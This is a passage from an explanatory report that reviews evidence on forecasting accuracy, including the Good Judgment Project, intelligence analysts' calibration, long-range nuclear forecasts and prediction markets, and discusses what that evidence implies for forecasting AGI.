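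Forecasts improved more with time than with training or teamwork. The score of an untrained person working alone (lower is better) improved from 0.46 in the first week to 0.26 in the last, as news came in and the deadline approached. No randomised treatment improved first-week forecasts by nearly as much. In the second year, training had a statistically clear effect only in the middle two weeks, and in the first week the trained teams scored slightly worse than the untrained ones. Forecasts of 100 percent were right only about 70 percent of the time when made in the first fifth of the time a question was open, against about 90 percent when made in the last fifth. This is a concern for using these methods to forecast AI several years ahead, because all such forecasts are early ones.

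### Selecting superforecasters

At the end of the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, about 2 percent of the total, into five elite teams of twelve. Their scores did not regress towards the average in the second year, although they should have if their success had been luck. In the middle two weeks, these superforecasters' average score was about half that of untrained people working alone (lower scores are better). *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the expected regression was absent two years in a row.

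This is good evidence that forecasting skill lasts. Mellers, Stone and colleagues found further evidence that doesn't rely on the elite teams. They identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions and tracked both groups through the remaining 174. The gap between the groups averaged more than half a standard deviation and lasted for the rest of the two years.

The Good Judgment Project provides much weaker evidence about how superforecasters become so accurate. The project chose them for their scores, so they differed from other forecasters before they joined an elite team. They then worked with other excellent forecasters, had a flattering title, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. To separate these causes, the project would have had to leave a random half of its top performers in ordinary teams. Because it moved all 60,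 nobody can say how much of the improvement came from talent, teammates or effort.

Two further results are relevant to choosing whom to ask about AI. Moore and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as experts on a question were not reliably more accurate on it, and that forecasters with three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one. The first result means that a forecaster's own claim to expertise is a poor reason to give that person's forecast more weight. It does not show that expertise is worthless, since few of these volunteers were leading authorities on the Greek debt crisis or North Korea's nuclear programme.

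### Weighting and extremizing

The project's best formula for combining forecasts gave more weight to people with good past scores and discounted old forecasts. It then extremized the result by raising its odds to a power, as described earlier.

An example with two forecasters shows the reason for extremizing. Suppose a question starts at even odds, and each forecaster finds one piece of evidence, unrelated to the other's, that justifies a forecast of 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew both pieces would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. The plain average of the two forecasts is still 70 percent, which is too cautious.

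Extremizing corrects for this. If the combined forecast is p, the odds are p/(1 − p). Raising these to a power, a, and turning them back into a probability gives

extremized forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With a = 1 nothing changes, and a = 2 gives the 84 percent in the example. In the government's case study, the algorithm might raise an average of 70 percent to 90 percent if the beliefs of previously accurate forecasters warranted it, which would require an a of about 2.6.

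The right value of a depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If both had read the same article, setting a = 2 would count it twice.

The formula also treats 50 percent as the point of ignorance, which can distort forecasts of unlikely events. Suppose two forecasters know only that a certain kind of event happens one time in ten. Both say 10 percent, which is also the best combined forecast. With a = 2, the formula turns it into about 1 percent, because it treats the shared base rate as two separate reasons for doubt. If the event happens, the Brier score worsens from 1.62 to 1.95, where 2 is the worst possible. The score understates the harm to an official who prepared for a risk of about 1 in 80 when the evidence supported 1 in 10.

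On one question in the tournament, most forecasters leaned the same way and were wrong. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of the year. The project's best forecasters began at about 20 percent, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the months passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Someone who forecast 15 percent throughout would have scored 1.44, and extremizing that forecast with a = 2 would have lowered it to 3 percent.

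One surprise does not discredit a method that improved hundreds of other forecasts, and an event with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five. On questions about elections and ceasefires, the project could check whether the gains from extremizing outweighed its occasional large errors. But nobody can make that check for the arrival of AGI, so it is safer not to extremize the combined forecast.

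### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues used the tournament to test the poets' claim that precise probabilities add nothing. They replaced each of the 888,328 forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions, with the midpoint of a verbal band. For example, "likely" in Directive 203 covers 55 to 80 percent, so a forecast of 60 percent becomes 67.5 percent. They then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

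| Way of expressing probability | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, as with "we judge" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Precision therefore carries information, though for most people the directive's seven bands lose very little of it. Much more is lost through the cruder language that analysts often use, such as "we assess with high confidence". Friedman and colleagues also found the pattern at every forecast range in their data and across regions and topics.

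The very large percentages for superforecasters can be misleading because a small change to an almost perfect score is a large percentage loss. If a superforecaster gives 1 percent to an event that does not happen, rounding that forecast into the lowest of three equal bands turns it into about 17 percent and makes the score 278 times worse, although it is still good. Such cases have less effect on the median losses, which are 1.7 percent for the directive's bands and 54.7 percent for three bands.

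Whether precision helps at the extremes depends on the forecaster. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below 14 percent or above 86 percent, the outer two of seven equal bands, superforecasters became much less accurate. The median score for the whole group improved slightly, apparently because many people's most extreme forecasts were too extreme. In the debate about extinction from AI, estimates of 0.38 percent and 3 percent would both be described as "almost no chance", which hides a large disagreement. But the study gives no evidence that an ordinary forecaster can tell the two numbers apart.

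Every forecaster in the study entered a number, which the researchers rounded afterwards, so the study did not test the effect of forecasting in words. Analysts who had to choose a phrase from the start might think differently about the question. Friedman and colleagues reply that to pick the right phrase, an analyst already has to decide where the judgment falls on the scale. They add that a direct comparison is hard to design because words are difficult to score.

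### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The tournament tested forecasting methods far more thoroughly than the agencies have tested the structured analytic techniques they teach. In a RAND report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found that agencies had greatly increased their use of these techniques after the mistaken estimates on Iraqi weapons but had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved analysis. Managers and analysts interviewed in 2014 indicated that none of their agencies routinely measured the effect.

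Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, is among the most important of these techniques. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. Suppose an army masses on a border, and the possible explanations are an invasion, an exercise and a bluff. The presence of troops fits all three, so it doesn't help the analyst choose. Large blood supplies in field hospitals are more useful evidence because they fit an exercise badly. The technique is supposed to prevent confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes.

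The older experiments that Artner and colleagues review give mixed results:

- The Joint Military Intelligence College published two controlled experiments in 2000 with analysts at military intelligence centres. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other.
- The Mitre Corporation found in 2004 that ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people without a professional intelligence background. It tested people working individually, whereas agencies often use the technique in groups.

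Later trials with intelligence analysts are more discouraging. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned ACH with colleagues who used no set method, on a problem where the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the other group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent.

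In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) or not, then coded their written work to study how they reasoned. Those who had learned ACH did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the technique may have made judgments less consistent and more prone to error.

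Defenders of ACH can reasonably object that a small trial on an artificial problem cannot settle the technique's value on the real problems agencies use it for, and that analysts who skip steps have not given it a fair test. But an agency needs to know how well the technique works when its own staff use it, and busy staff will skip steps too. RAND's interviewees almost universally said that many analysts find structured techniques too time-consuming.

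Accuracy may also be the wrong standard for some of these techniques. In a small sample of intelligence publications, Artner and colleagues found that papers that used the techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes and implications. The analysts who used them were not chosen at random, so they may have been more thorough or had more time. Still, considering more outcomes is a benefit that a Brier score does not measure. In the National Academies' *Forecasting and Anticipatory Thinking* (2018), Gary Klein, who studies expert judgment, similarly calls it misguided to evaluate analysts solely on accuracy. But he also rejects strict procedures, and says analysts have told him that some of their major successes came when they broke the rules of their tradecraft.

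For AI, ACH looks better suited to explaining something that has already happened than to forecasting. An agency might use it to assess whether a foreign company has stopped publishing its research because of a breakthrough, a chip shortage or new secrecy rules. It is less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive, because the possible dates don't form a short list that existing evidence can narrow down.

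### How far the results carry over to AI

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained forecasters did better because they were more able or more motivated to begin with. Only 7 percent of participants dropped out in the first year and 3 percent in the second, so selective dropout is not a plausible explanation either. Training and teamwork caused the improvement among these volunteers, most of whom were American men with postgraduate education. AI researchers are not obviously harder to teach, and a 45-minute course is short enough to try with them.

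Nobody randomised the questions, though, and the way they were chosen makes the results hard to apply to advanced AI. Moore and colleagues explain that IARPA wanted questions with unambiguous answers that would generally resolve within a year. It also avoided events that it thought had less than a 10 percent or more than a 90 percent chance. Friedman and colleagues report that the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. The horizon of a 2026 forecast about AGI in 2040 is more than sixty times as long, and the tournament contains no forecasts from which to estimate how much of the benefit would remain at that range. Forecasts of extinction, at a few percent or less, also fall outside the range of probabilities IARPA was aiming for.

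In the tournament's last year, trained forecasters marked which lessons they had used for each forecast, and using reference classes was most clearly associated with better scores. That lesson is easy to apply to whether a prime minister will stay in office through the winter, because there are many past cases to compare. It would also help forecast whether a company will release a model by its announced date, or whether the best score on a public test will pass a given figure within four months. It is much less help in forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, which has few precedents.

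## Older forecasts checked against what happened

IARPA's tournament used volunteers, who answered questions that the organisers set. Working analysts largely choose which forecasts to put in a report, must defend them to a manager, and send them to officials who may act on them. Checking their old reports against what happened can show how well forecasting works under those conditions.

### A Canadian intelligence unit

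In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked the forecasts in reports that fifteen Canadian analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts worked for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises the Privy Council Office and other senior government readers.

Unlike most of their peers, these intelligence analysts put a probability out of ten beside each forecast in the internal version of a report, such as 1 for "very unlikely" or 9 for "almost certain". The finished version left the numbers out.

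The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were plain forecasts. The rest explained past events or had the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Analysts had assigned probabilities to 1,943 of the forecasts. They considered the wording of the others, such as "could" or "might", too vague to translate into numbers. Two outside experts looked up the outcomes and could give a clear yes or no in 1,562 cases. As a check, both coded the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90 percent. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

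The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, on the scale where a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. Mandel and Barnes split that score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the events' overall frequency as the probability. Discrimination is how much the analysts improved on that score by telling likely events from unlikely ones. It equaled about 76 percent of the uncertainty. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Its square root, 12.7 percentage points, is a typical gap.

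A second measure of discrimination is the area under the curve. The curve shows how many real events a forecaster catches, and how many false alarms come with them, as the probability that counts as an alarm is lowered from 100 percent to 0. The area under it is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. If an analyst gave 90 and 40 percent to two coups that took place, and 60 and 10 percent to two that did not, the analyst ranked three of the four possible pairs correctly, so the area is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

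The Canadian analysts scored 0.940; the similarity to the 94 percent above is a coincidence. The score does not reflect calibration, since an analyst who halved every probability would rank the events in the same order and get the same score.

### Timid forecasts

The analysts' calibration error came mostly from underconfidence, meaning that their probabilities were too close to 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes corrected this with the extremizing formula from the tournament. With a power of 2.2, which worked best, the formula turns a forecast of 75 percent into about 92 percent. The correction reduced the typical gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

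They chose the power using the same forecasts on which they tested it, which makes the correction look more effective than it should. They advise other agencies to study their own records before copying the correction, which is good advice because other groups may be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials, notes that political psychologists often consider such officials overconfident. Extremizing an overconfident group's forecasts would make them worse. Nobody knows whether forecasts of AGI should be made more or less extreme.

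The Canadian analysts were most underconfident about the questions that experts rated as harder or more important, even though people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, and expected to be held accountable for mistakes on important subjects. This is plausible, but the study could not test it because it had no comparison group of analysts who were free of such pressure.

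Senior analysts, generally those with more than four years in the unit, were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, with an area under the curve of 0.951 against 0.909. They were no less underconfident, which fits the tournament's finding that experience did not improve calibration. The difference between senior and junior analysts may also reflect which countries they covered, since these were not assigned at random.

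### Were the questions easy?

An analyst can get a high score by forecasting obvious things, such as that the sun will rise. The uncertainty figure of 0.240 implies that the forecast events happened about 40 or 60 percent of the time, so the answer was not nearly always "no". But the mix of yes and no answers depends on wording, because the same forecast can be written as "the president will stay in office" or "the president will not fall". Someone who always expected things to stay as they were could therefore have given a good mix of both answers. Mandel and Barnes give no score for such a person, so we can't tell how much of the analysts' success came from expecting continuity.

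Some evidence suggests that the forecasts were not trivial. On the questions that experts rated as harder, the area under the curve was still 0.913. The follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), examined 3,622 forecasts and translated their verbal probabilities into numbers. It again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. Forecasts that reports presented as key judgments were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts that analysts made with near certainty, which should have been the easy ones, discriminated less well than the others.

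The researchers could score only 2,013 of the forecasts in the follow-up. The other 1,609, or 44 percent, were too imprecise. When the researchers counted each of these as a 50 percent forecast, the analysts still did much better than several kinds of guesswork. This makes the scores more credible, but officials who received the reports still had to interpret the vague forecasts.

In Tetlock's earlier study of political forecasts, the best experts' predictions explained about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76 percent for the Canadian analysts' predictions. This does not show that the Canadians were better forecasters, because Tetlock gave his experts their questions, whereas the analysts could leave out anything on which they had no firm view. A fair comparison would use the same questions for both groups, as a later study did when it compared intelligence reports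 with a prediction market.

The more serious limit for AI is that the Canadian forecasts extended at most about a year ahead. Forecasts that resolved within six months were about as accurate as those that took longer, but a difference of a few months is little evidence of how accurate forecasts about 2040 would be.

### How accuracy fades

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives unpublished figures from the Good Judgment Project on how accuracy changed with the time left before a question closed. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did little better than chance, with an area under the curve close to 0.5. Superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline at longer ranges, though he says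 nobody can know from these data.

He also corrects the common belief that Tetlock's earlier study found experts' accuracy falls to chance within five years. By Tetlock's scores, experts explained only about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13 percent at the longer ranges, usually three to five years.

Tetlock had also asked some questions with much later deadlines. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last deadline passed in 2022. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare that it had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also forecast whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Everyone gave probabilities for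 the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

The researchers compared specialists in each subject with well-educated people from other fields. The table also includes a rule that gives every change a probability of zero. Its Brier score is the share of cases in which a change happened.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
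| Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

In forecasts looking 25 years ahead, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a bomb test at an average of 72 percent for the countries that went on to test one and 9 percent for those that did not. The other forecasters' averages were 52 and 13 percent. The specialists were not simply alarmists, since they were wrong 23 percent of the time when they put the chance of a test above 50 percent, while the others were wrong 45 percent of the time. In forecasts about borders, specialists had no advantage at any time span.

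This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast political events 25 years ahead, but it is weak. All the successes on nuclear weapons concern three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, but a forecaster who was right about Pakistan in 1997 gets credit for it at 5, 10 and 25 years. The number of independent successes is therefore much smaller. There were also only four specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues call the evidence wobbly and offer it as a reason to run better studies.

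Combining forecasts helped most at the longest range. A formula that tries to pool different people's private information did best at 5 and 10 years, but at 25 years the plain average was slightly better. This may be because specialised knowledge goes out of date, so forecasters' disagreements about the distant future are mostly random error, which averaging reduces. If so, that is another reason to prefer a plain average for forecasts of AGI.

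### Adding up risk over decades

Long forecasts also require some arithmetic that people tend to get wrong. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A constant risk of 20 percent every five years compounds to 36 percent over ten years and 67 percent over 25. When people in the study gave 10 percent or more for the first five years, most of their later forecasts were lower than a constant risk would imply. They seem to have stayed too close to their first number. The nuclear specialists' forecasts came closest to those implied by a constant risk.

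The same check can reveal hidden assumptions in a forecast about AI. If the chance per year stays constant, a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving within five years implies a 41 percent chance within 25 years. Someone who gives 10 percent for five years but only 15 percent for 25 must think the chance per year will fall sharply, perhaps because they expect investment to collapse. That view may be sensible, but they should be able to defend it.

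Forecasts of nuclear war are harder to judge. In 1997, the nuclear specialists on average gave nuclear war a 5 percent chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13 percent. No war broke out, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the specialists averaging 0.85 and the others 0.73 (lower scores are better).

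A decade without an AI catastrophe will make the people who gave the lowest probabilities look best, whether or not they understood the danger. If the true risk of some catastrophe were 1 percent a year, ten years would pass without one about nine times out of ten. Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring such forecasts with a logarithmic rule. If the event happens, this rule penalizes a tiny probability far more heavily than the Brier score does. That gives forecasters a reason not to round a small risk down to zero, but there are still too few outcomes to test their forecasts.

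### Why slow change is the easier case

Tetlock and colleagues chose nuclear status and borders because both change rarely and have known causes, which gives forecasters a fair chance. They think a few questions might be enough to predict a nuclear specialist's forecast: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it thinks its existence is under threat, and whether allies can reassure it or outsiders can pressure it into stopping. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

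That forecaster knew that a bomb was possible, what it required, and which governments were trying to build one. A person forecasting AGI in 1997 knew none of the corresponding facts, and even today nobody knows what AGI requires. Assuming no change is also a good first guess for borders but a bad one for AI capabilities. The study supports long-range forecasts about things that change slowly, such as which countries will have an advanced chip industry in 2045, much more than it supports forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

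### Who was building a bomb

Intelligence estimates of nuclear programmes are probably the archived forecasts most similar to forecasts about AI companies. In both cases, a few organisations work partly in secret on a technology that could change the balance of power, and outsiders try to judge their progress.

Early US forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb put it too late. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, US agencies thought towards the end of the Second World War that the most probable date was 1953, but the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. Leslie Groves said it would take them twenty years, so he was much further off than the agencies even though he had directed the American bomb project. President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one.

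After that, overestimates became more common than underestimates. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of the study that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014 as "Misestimation", examined US intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. Overestimates of their progress were much more common than underestimates or accurate assessments. The paper attributes this mainly to policy-related causes, and to a lesser extent to the agencies' culture and organisation.

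The distinction between intentions and progress is important here. Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) looked at whether US estimates from 1957 to 1966 correctly judged which countries wanted the bomb, or would want it, usually within ten years. Close to 80 percent of the testable judgments were right, but the average hides a sudden improvement. Miller's online appendix gives the share for each year:

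| Year of estimate | Testable judgments | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 18 | 39% |
| 1958 | 25 | 56% |
| 1960 | 36 | 92% |
| 1961 | 32 | 81% |
| 1963 | 27 | 85% |

The early errors were mostly false alarms. In 1957 and 1958, analysts were certain in 14 cases that a country was seeking the bomb or would seek it, and they were right in only six. From 1960 to 1966, they were right in 29 of 31 such cases. In the 1950s they had wrongly suspected seven countries, including Canada, Belgium and Japan, at least twice each, and their judgments of all seven were much better in the 1960s.

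Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their mistakes, and the CIA did write a study in 1960 of how valid its 1958 estimate had been. Miller also considers other explanations and finds them weak. Most of the countries where the estimates improved were not the ones new spy satellites were photographing. Eight of the thirteen members of Kent's Board of National Estimates in 1957 were still on it in both 1958 and 1960, so turnover cannot easily explain the improvement between those two years. The share of untestable judgments did not rise, so analysts were not protecting themselves with vaguer language. Ruling out other explanations is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that checking old forecasts can make later ones better.

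As in Kent's runway example, satellites could show a reactor but not what a government would do with it. Miller's appendix quotes the historian Jeffrey Richelson, who called India's decision about the bomb a mystery that not even the Indian government could have solved at the time. Whether the forecasts came true also depended on what the US government did. US opposition helped to keep West Germany from building a bomb. The estimates of 1960 and 1961 did not mention this opposition, but those from 1963 onwards took account of West German worries about how the United States and other allies would react.

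For AI, these records are less encouraging than Miller's percentages. The agencies learned to judge intentions, but several AI companies already say openly that they intend to build AGI. Outsiders want to know how close the companies are, and US agencies were most often wrong about that kind of progress. Forecasters also can't safely assume that the next error will be in the usual direction, because it may resemble the one about the Soviet bomb. Good Authority, a political science site, cites a report that President Trump was told he would have at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city. North Korea tested one with apparently enough range in November 2017, his first year in office.

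### What people predicted about technology

Researchers have been making long-range forecasts of computing and automation for more than sixty years, and these should be a better reference class than bombs. In 1964 at RAND, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer used the Delphi method, which Helmer had helped invent, to collect experts' forecasts on subjects including automation. Muehlhauser tried to grade old forecasts of this kind and found that he could learn little from them.

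Much of the difficulty in grading older forecasts comes from their wording. A 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". By 2000 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no computer could hold an ordinary conversation. Whether the forecast is marked right depends on whether the grader takes chess as a sign of high IQ or requires general intelligence. Another forecast from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of users or millions.

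Other forecasts were precise enough to check. One 1972 forecast was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. But a precise forecast can still be hard to grade if the statistics are missing. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the graders found two sources that disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

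Even with good data, the grader has to decide what the forecaster was claiming. A study of several hundred old forecasts, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, treated each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast put the share of working-age Canadian women with jobs in 1990 at 55.2 percent. The true figure was 58.5 percent, which most people would call close, but the study marked the forecast as a failure because the rate had already reached 55 percent in 1985. This method also counts a correct forecast that something will still exist as a mistake. The study marked a forecast about the antennas that would communicate with spacecraft in 1985 as 13 years out because the antennas were already in place in 1972.

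Earlier forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. If half of someone's predictions came true, that is a good result if they gave each one a 50 percent chance, but a terrible one if they gave each 90 percent. They also usually left no baseline to compare their forecasts with, such as a simple extension of the trend or the guesses of educated outsiders at the time. Many had little reason to care, because nobody planned to check the forecasts. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies ever went back to check them.

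Most of these faults are avoidable. Forecasters can write down probabilities, record a simple baseline on the same day and agree on who will grade the forecasts, and the newer tournaments on AI do much of this. Vagueness is harder to remove, because people care about AGI for reasons that no single test captures. Muehlhauser describes a way around this problem, in which forecasters name a judge in advance and predict the judge's decision. Metaculus did this for a question about whether a supposed new kind of nuclear reaction would prove effective before 2019. Two named people were to settle the question, and if they disagreed, three physicists would vote.

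A panel could rule on "high-IQ machines" in the same way. Forecasters would then partly be predicting the panel's judgment, and its members may raise their standards as machines improve. For a question about 2045, somebody also has to make sure a panel still exists then.

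## Prediction markets inside intelligence agencies and on AI questions

The Canadian analysts chose which forecasts to make, so nobody could compare them fairly with other forecasters. Such comparisons are possible for a prediction market that US intelligence agencies ran on a classified network. Researchers have compared its prices with the agencies' own reports and with forecasts by outsiders who had no access to classified information.

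### How an automated market maker sets a price

In a prediction market that works like a stock exchange, every buyer needs a seller. A question on whether a border dispute will turn violent may attract only a dozen traders in a month, and a trader who wants to bet may find nobody to take the other side. To solve this, the economist Robin Hanson designed a program that trades with anyone at a posted price and changes the price after each trade (*Combinatorial Information Market Design*, 2003). The intelligence agencies' market used the logarithmic version of his design.

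A "yes" share pays one point if the event happens, and a "no" share pays one point if it does not. Suppose traders have bought y "yes" shares and n "no" shares so far. The program calculates

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

price of "yes" = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The sponsor chooses b, which determines how many shares it takes to move the price.

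With b = 100 and no shares sold, the price is 50 percent and C is 69.3. Someone who buys 50 "yes" shares raises C to 97.4, so the shares cost 28.1 points, and the price moves to about 62 percent. The next 50 shares cost 33.9 points and move the price to about 73 percent.

The formula rewards traders for moving the price to the probability they believe. If the event happens, the first buyer collects 50 points, for a profit of 21.9, which equals 100 × ln(0.622/0.5). If it does not happen, the buyer loses 28.1 points, which is 100 × ln(0.378/0.5) with the sign reversed. In both cases, the result is the logarithmic score for the new price minus the score for the old one. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score gives people the best expected result when they report what they believe. A trader who thinks the probability is 62 percent expects to gain about 3 points by buying the 50 shares, and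 buying more would reduce that gain.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that this arrangement also limits what the sponsor can lose. Each trader is paid for improving on the previous price, so the intermediate prices cancel and the sponsor's total payment depends only on the opening and closing prices. With b = 100 and an opening price of 50 percent, the sponsor can lose at most 69.3 points, however many people trade. Raising b to 1,000 increases the maximum loss to 693 points, but buying 50 shares then moves the price only to about 51 percent. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a LessWrong post, therefore treats b as what the sponsor pays for information and recommends a higher b for more important questions.

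This design seems to work better than a conventional exchange when there are few traders. Atanasov (2024) reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The logarithmic market was more accurate than one in which traders had to find each other, especially on questions that attracted few traders.

### The intelligence agencies' market

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market was open only to people with access to the classified network. Thousands took part, several hundred of them regularly, and they traded points instead of money. A typical question was whether a named armed group would clash with another before a certain date, and most questions stayed open for several months to a year. Administrators settled them using news reports or classified reports. According to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), the agencies sponsored work on the market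 and on a formula for prediction polls between 2010 and 2020, but struggled to use crowd forecasts systematically in their analysis.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tested the market against 41 reports that represented the consensus of analysts from several agencies. They turned 99 forecasts from the reports into market questions. The forecasts were in words, so five experienced analysts who had not traded on the market read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. Stastny and Lehner then compared those estimates with the market's price on the same day.

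The market's probabilities missed the outcome by 0.302 on average and the reports' probabilities by 0.416, where 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50 percent misses by 0.5. Traders had fresher news, because the questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. However, the market's lead shrank from 0.170 when the delay was at most 35 days to 0.017 when it was more than 50, and it should have grown with the delay if news explained it. The readers also made a separate estimate that took current events into account, which reduced the reports' average error only to 0.394.

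Neither method did well in absolute terms. Of the 15 events to which the market gave a probability of roughly 70 percent, four happened. Of the 24 events to which the reports gave that probability, eight happened. The study's calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who gave every event a probability of zero would have had an average error of about 0.18. Such forecasts would be useless for warning anyone, and average error makes extreme forecasts look better than they are. But the comparison suggests that both the analysts and the traders expected too much to happen.

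In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, Mandel (2019) disputed the result. The five readers had also given their own forecasts before opening the reports, and those forecasts were about as accurate as the market's.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
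| Readers' own forecast, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Five people working alone did as well as the market, so Mandel saw no evidence that the wisdom of crowds explained the market's lead over the reports. He also doubted that readers could set aside a forecast they had just made when they estimated what a report implied. The readers' own forecasts and their estimates had a correlation of 0.52, and readers who forecast badly also extracted bad forecasts from the reports. If their own forecasts influenced their estimates, the study measured the readers' skill as well as the reports' accuracy.

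The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers are forecasts of the same events and would be correlated even if every reader interpreted the reports perfectly. But the reports were certainly hard to interpret. For 83 of the questions, at least two people read the report, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. An official reading the same report would have had the same difficulty. The study therefore suggests that officials would get more accurate probabilities from a market than from prose reports. It is weaker evidence that traders understood the world better than the analysts who wrote them.

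The reports contained useful information besides their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader's own probability moved away from the one the report seemed to imply, and in 32 of those it became more accurate. Stastny and Lehner suggest using a crowd to estimate what will happen and written analysis to explain why.

Mandel proposes a cleaner test: analysts using conventional methods would answer the same questions as the market, some with the official probability terms and others with numbers. Traders on the intelligence market had volunteered, picked their own questions and decided when to update. Analysts seldom have these freedoms, so even in a fair comparison, a difference in scores could have several causes.

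### Did outsiders beat analysts who had secrets?

A more famous comparison involves the Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's tournament. In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that its top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts. People often cite this as proof that superforecasters beat the CIA.

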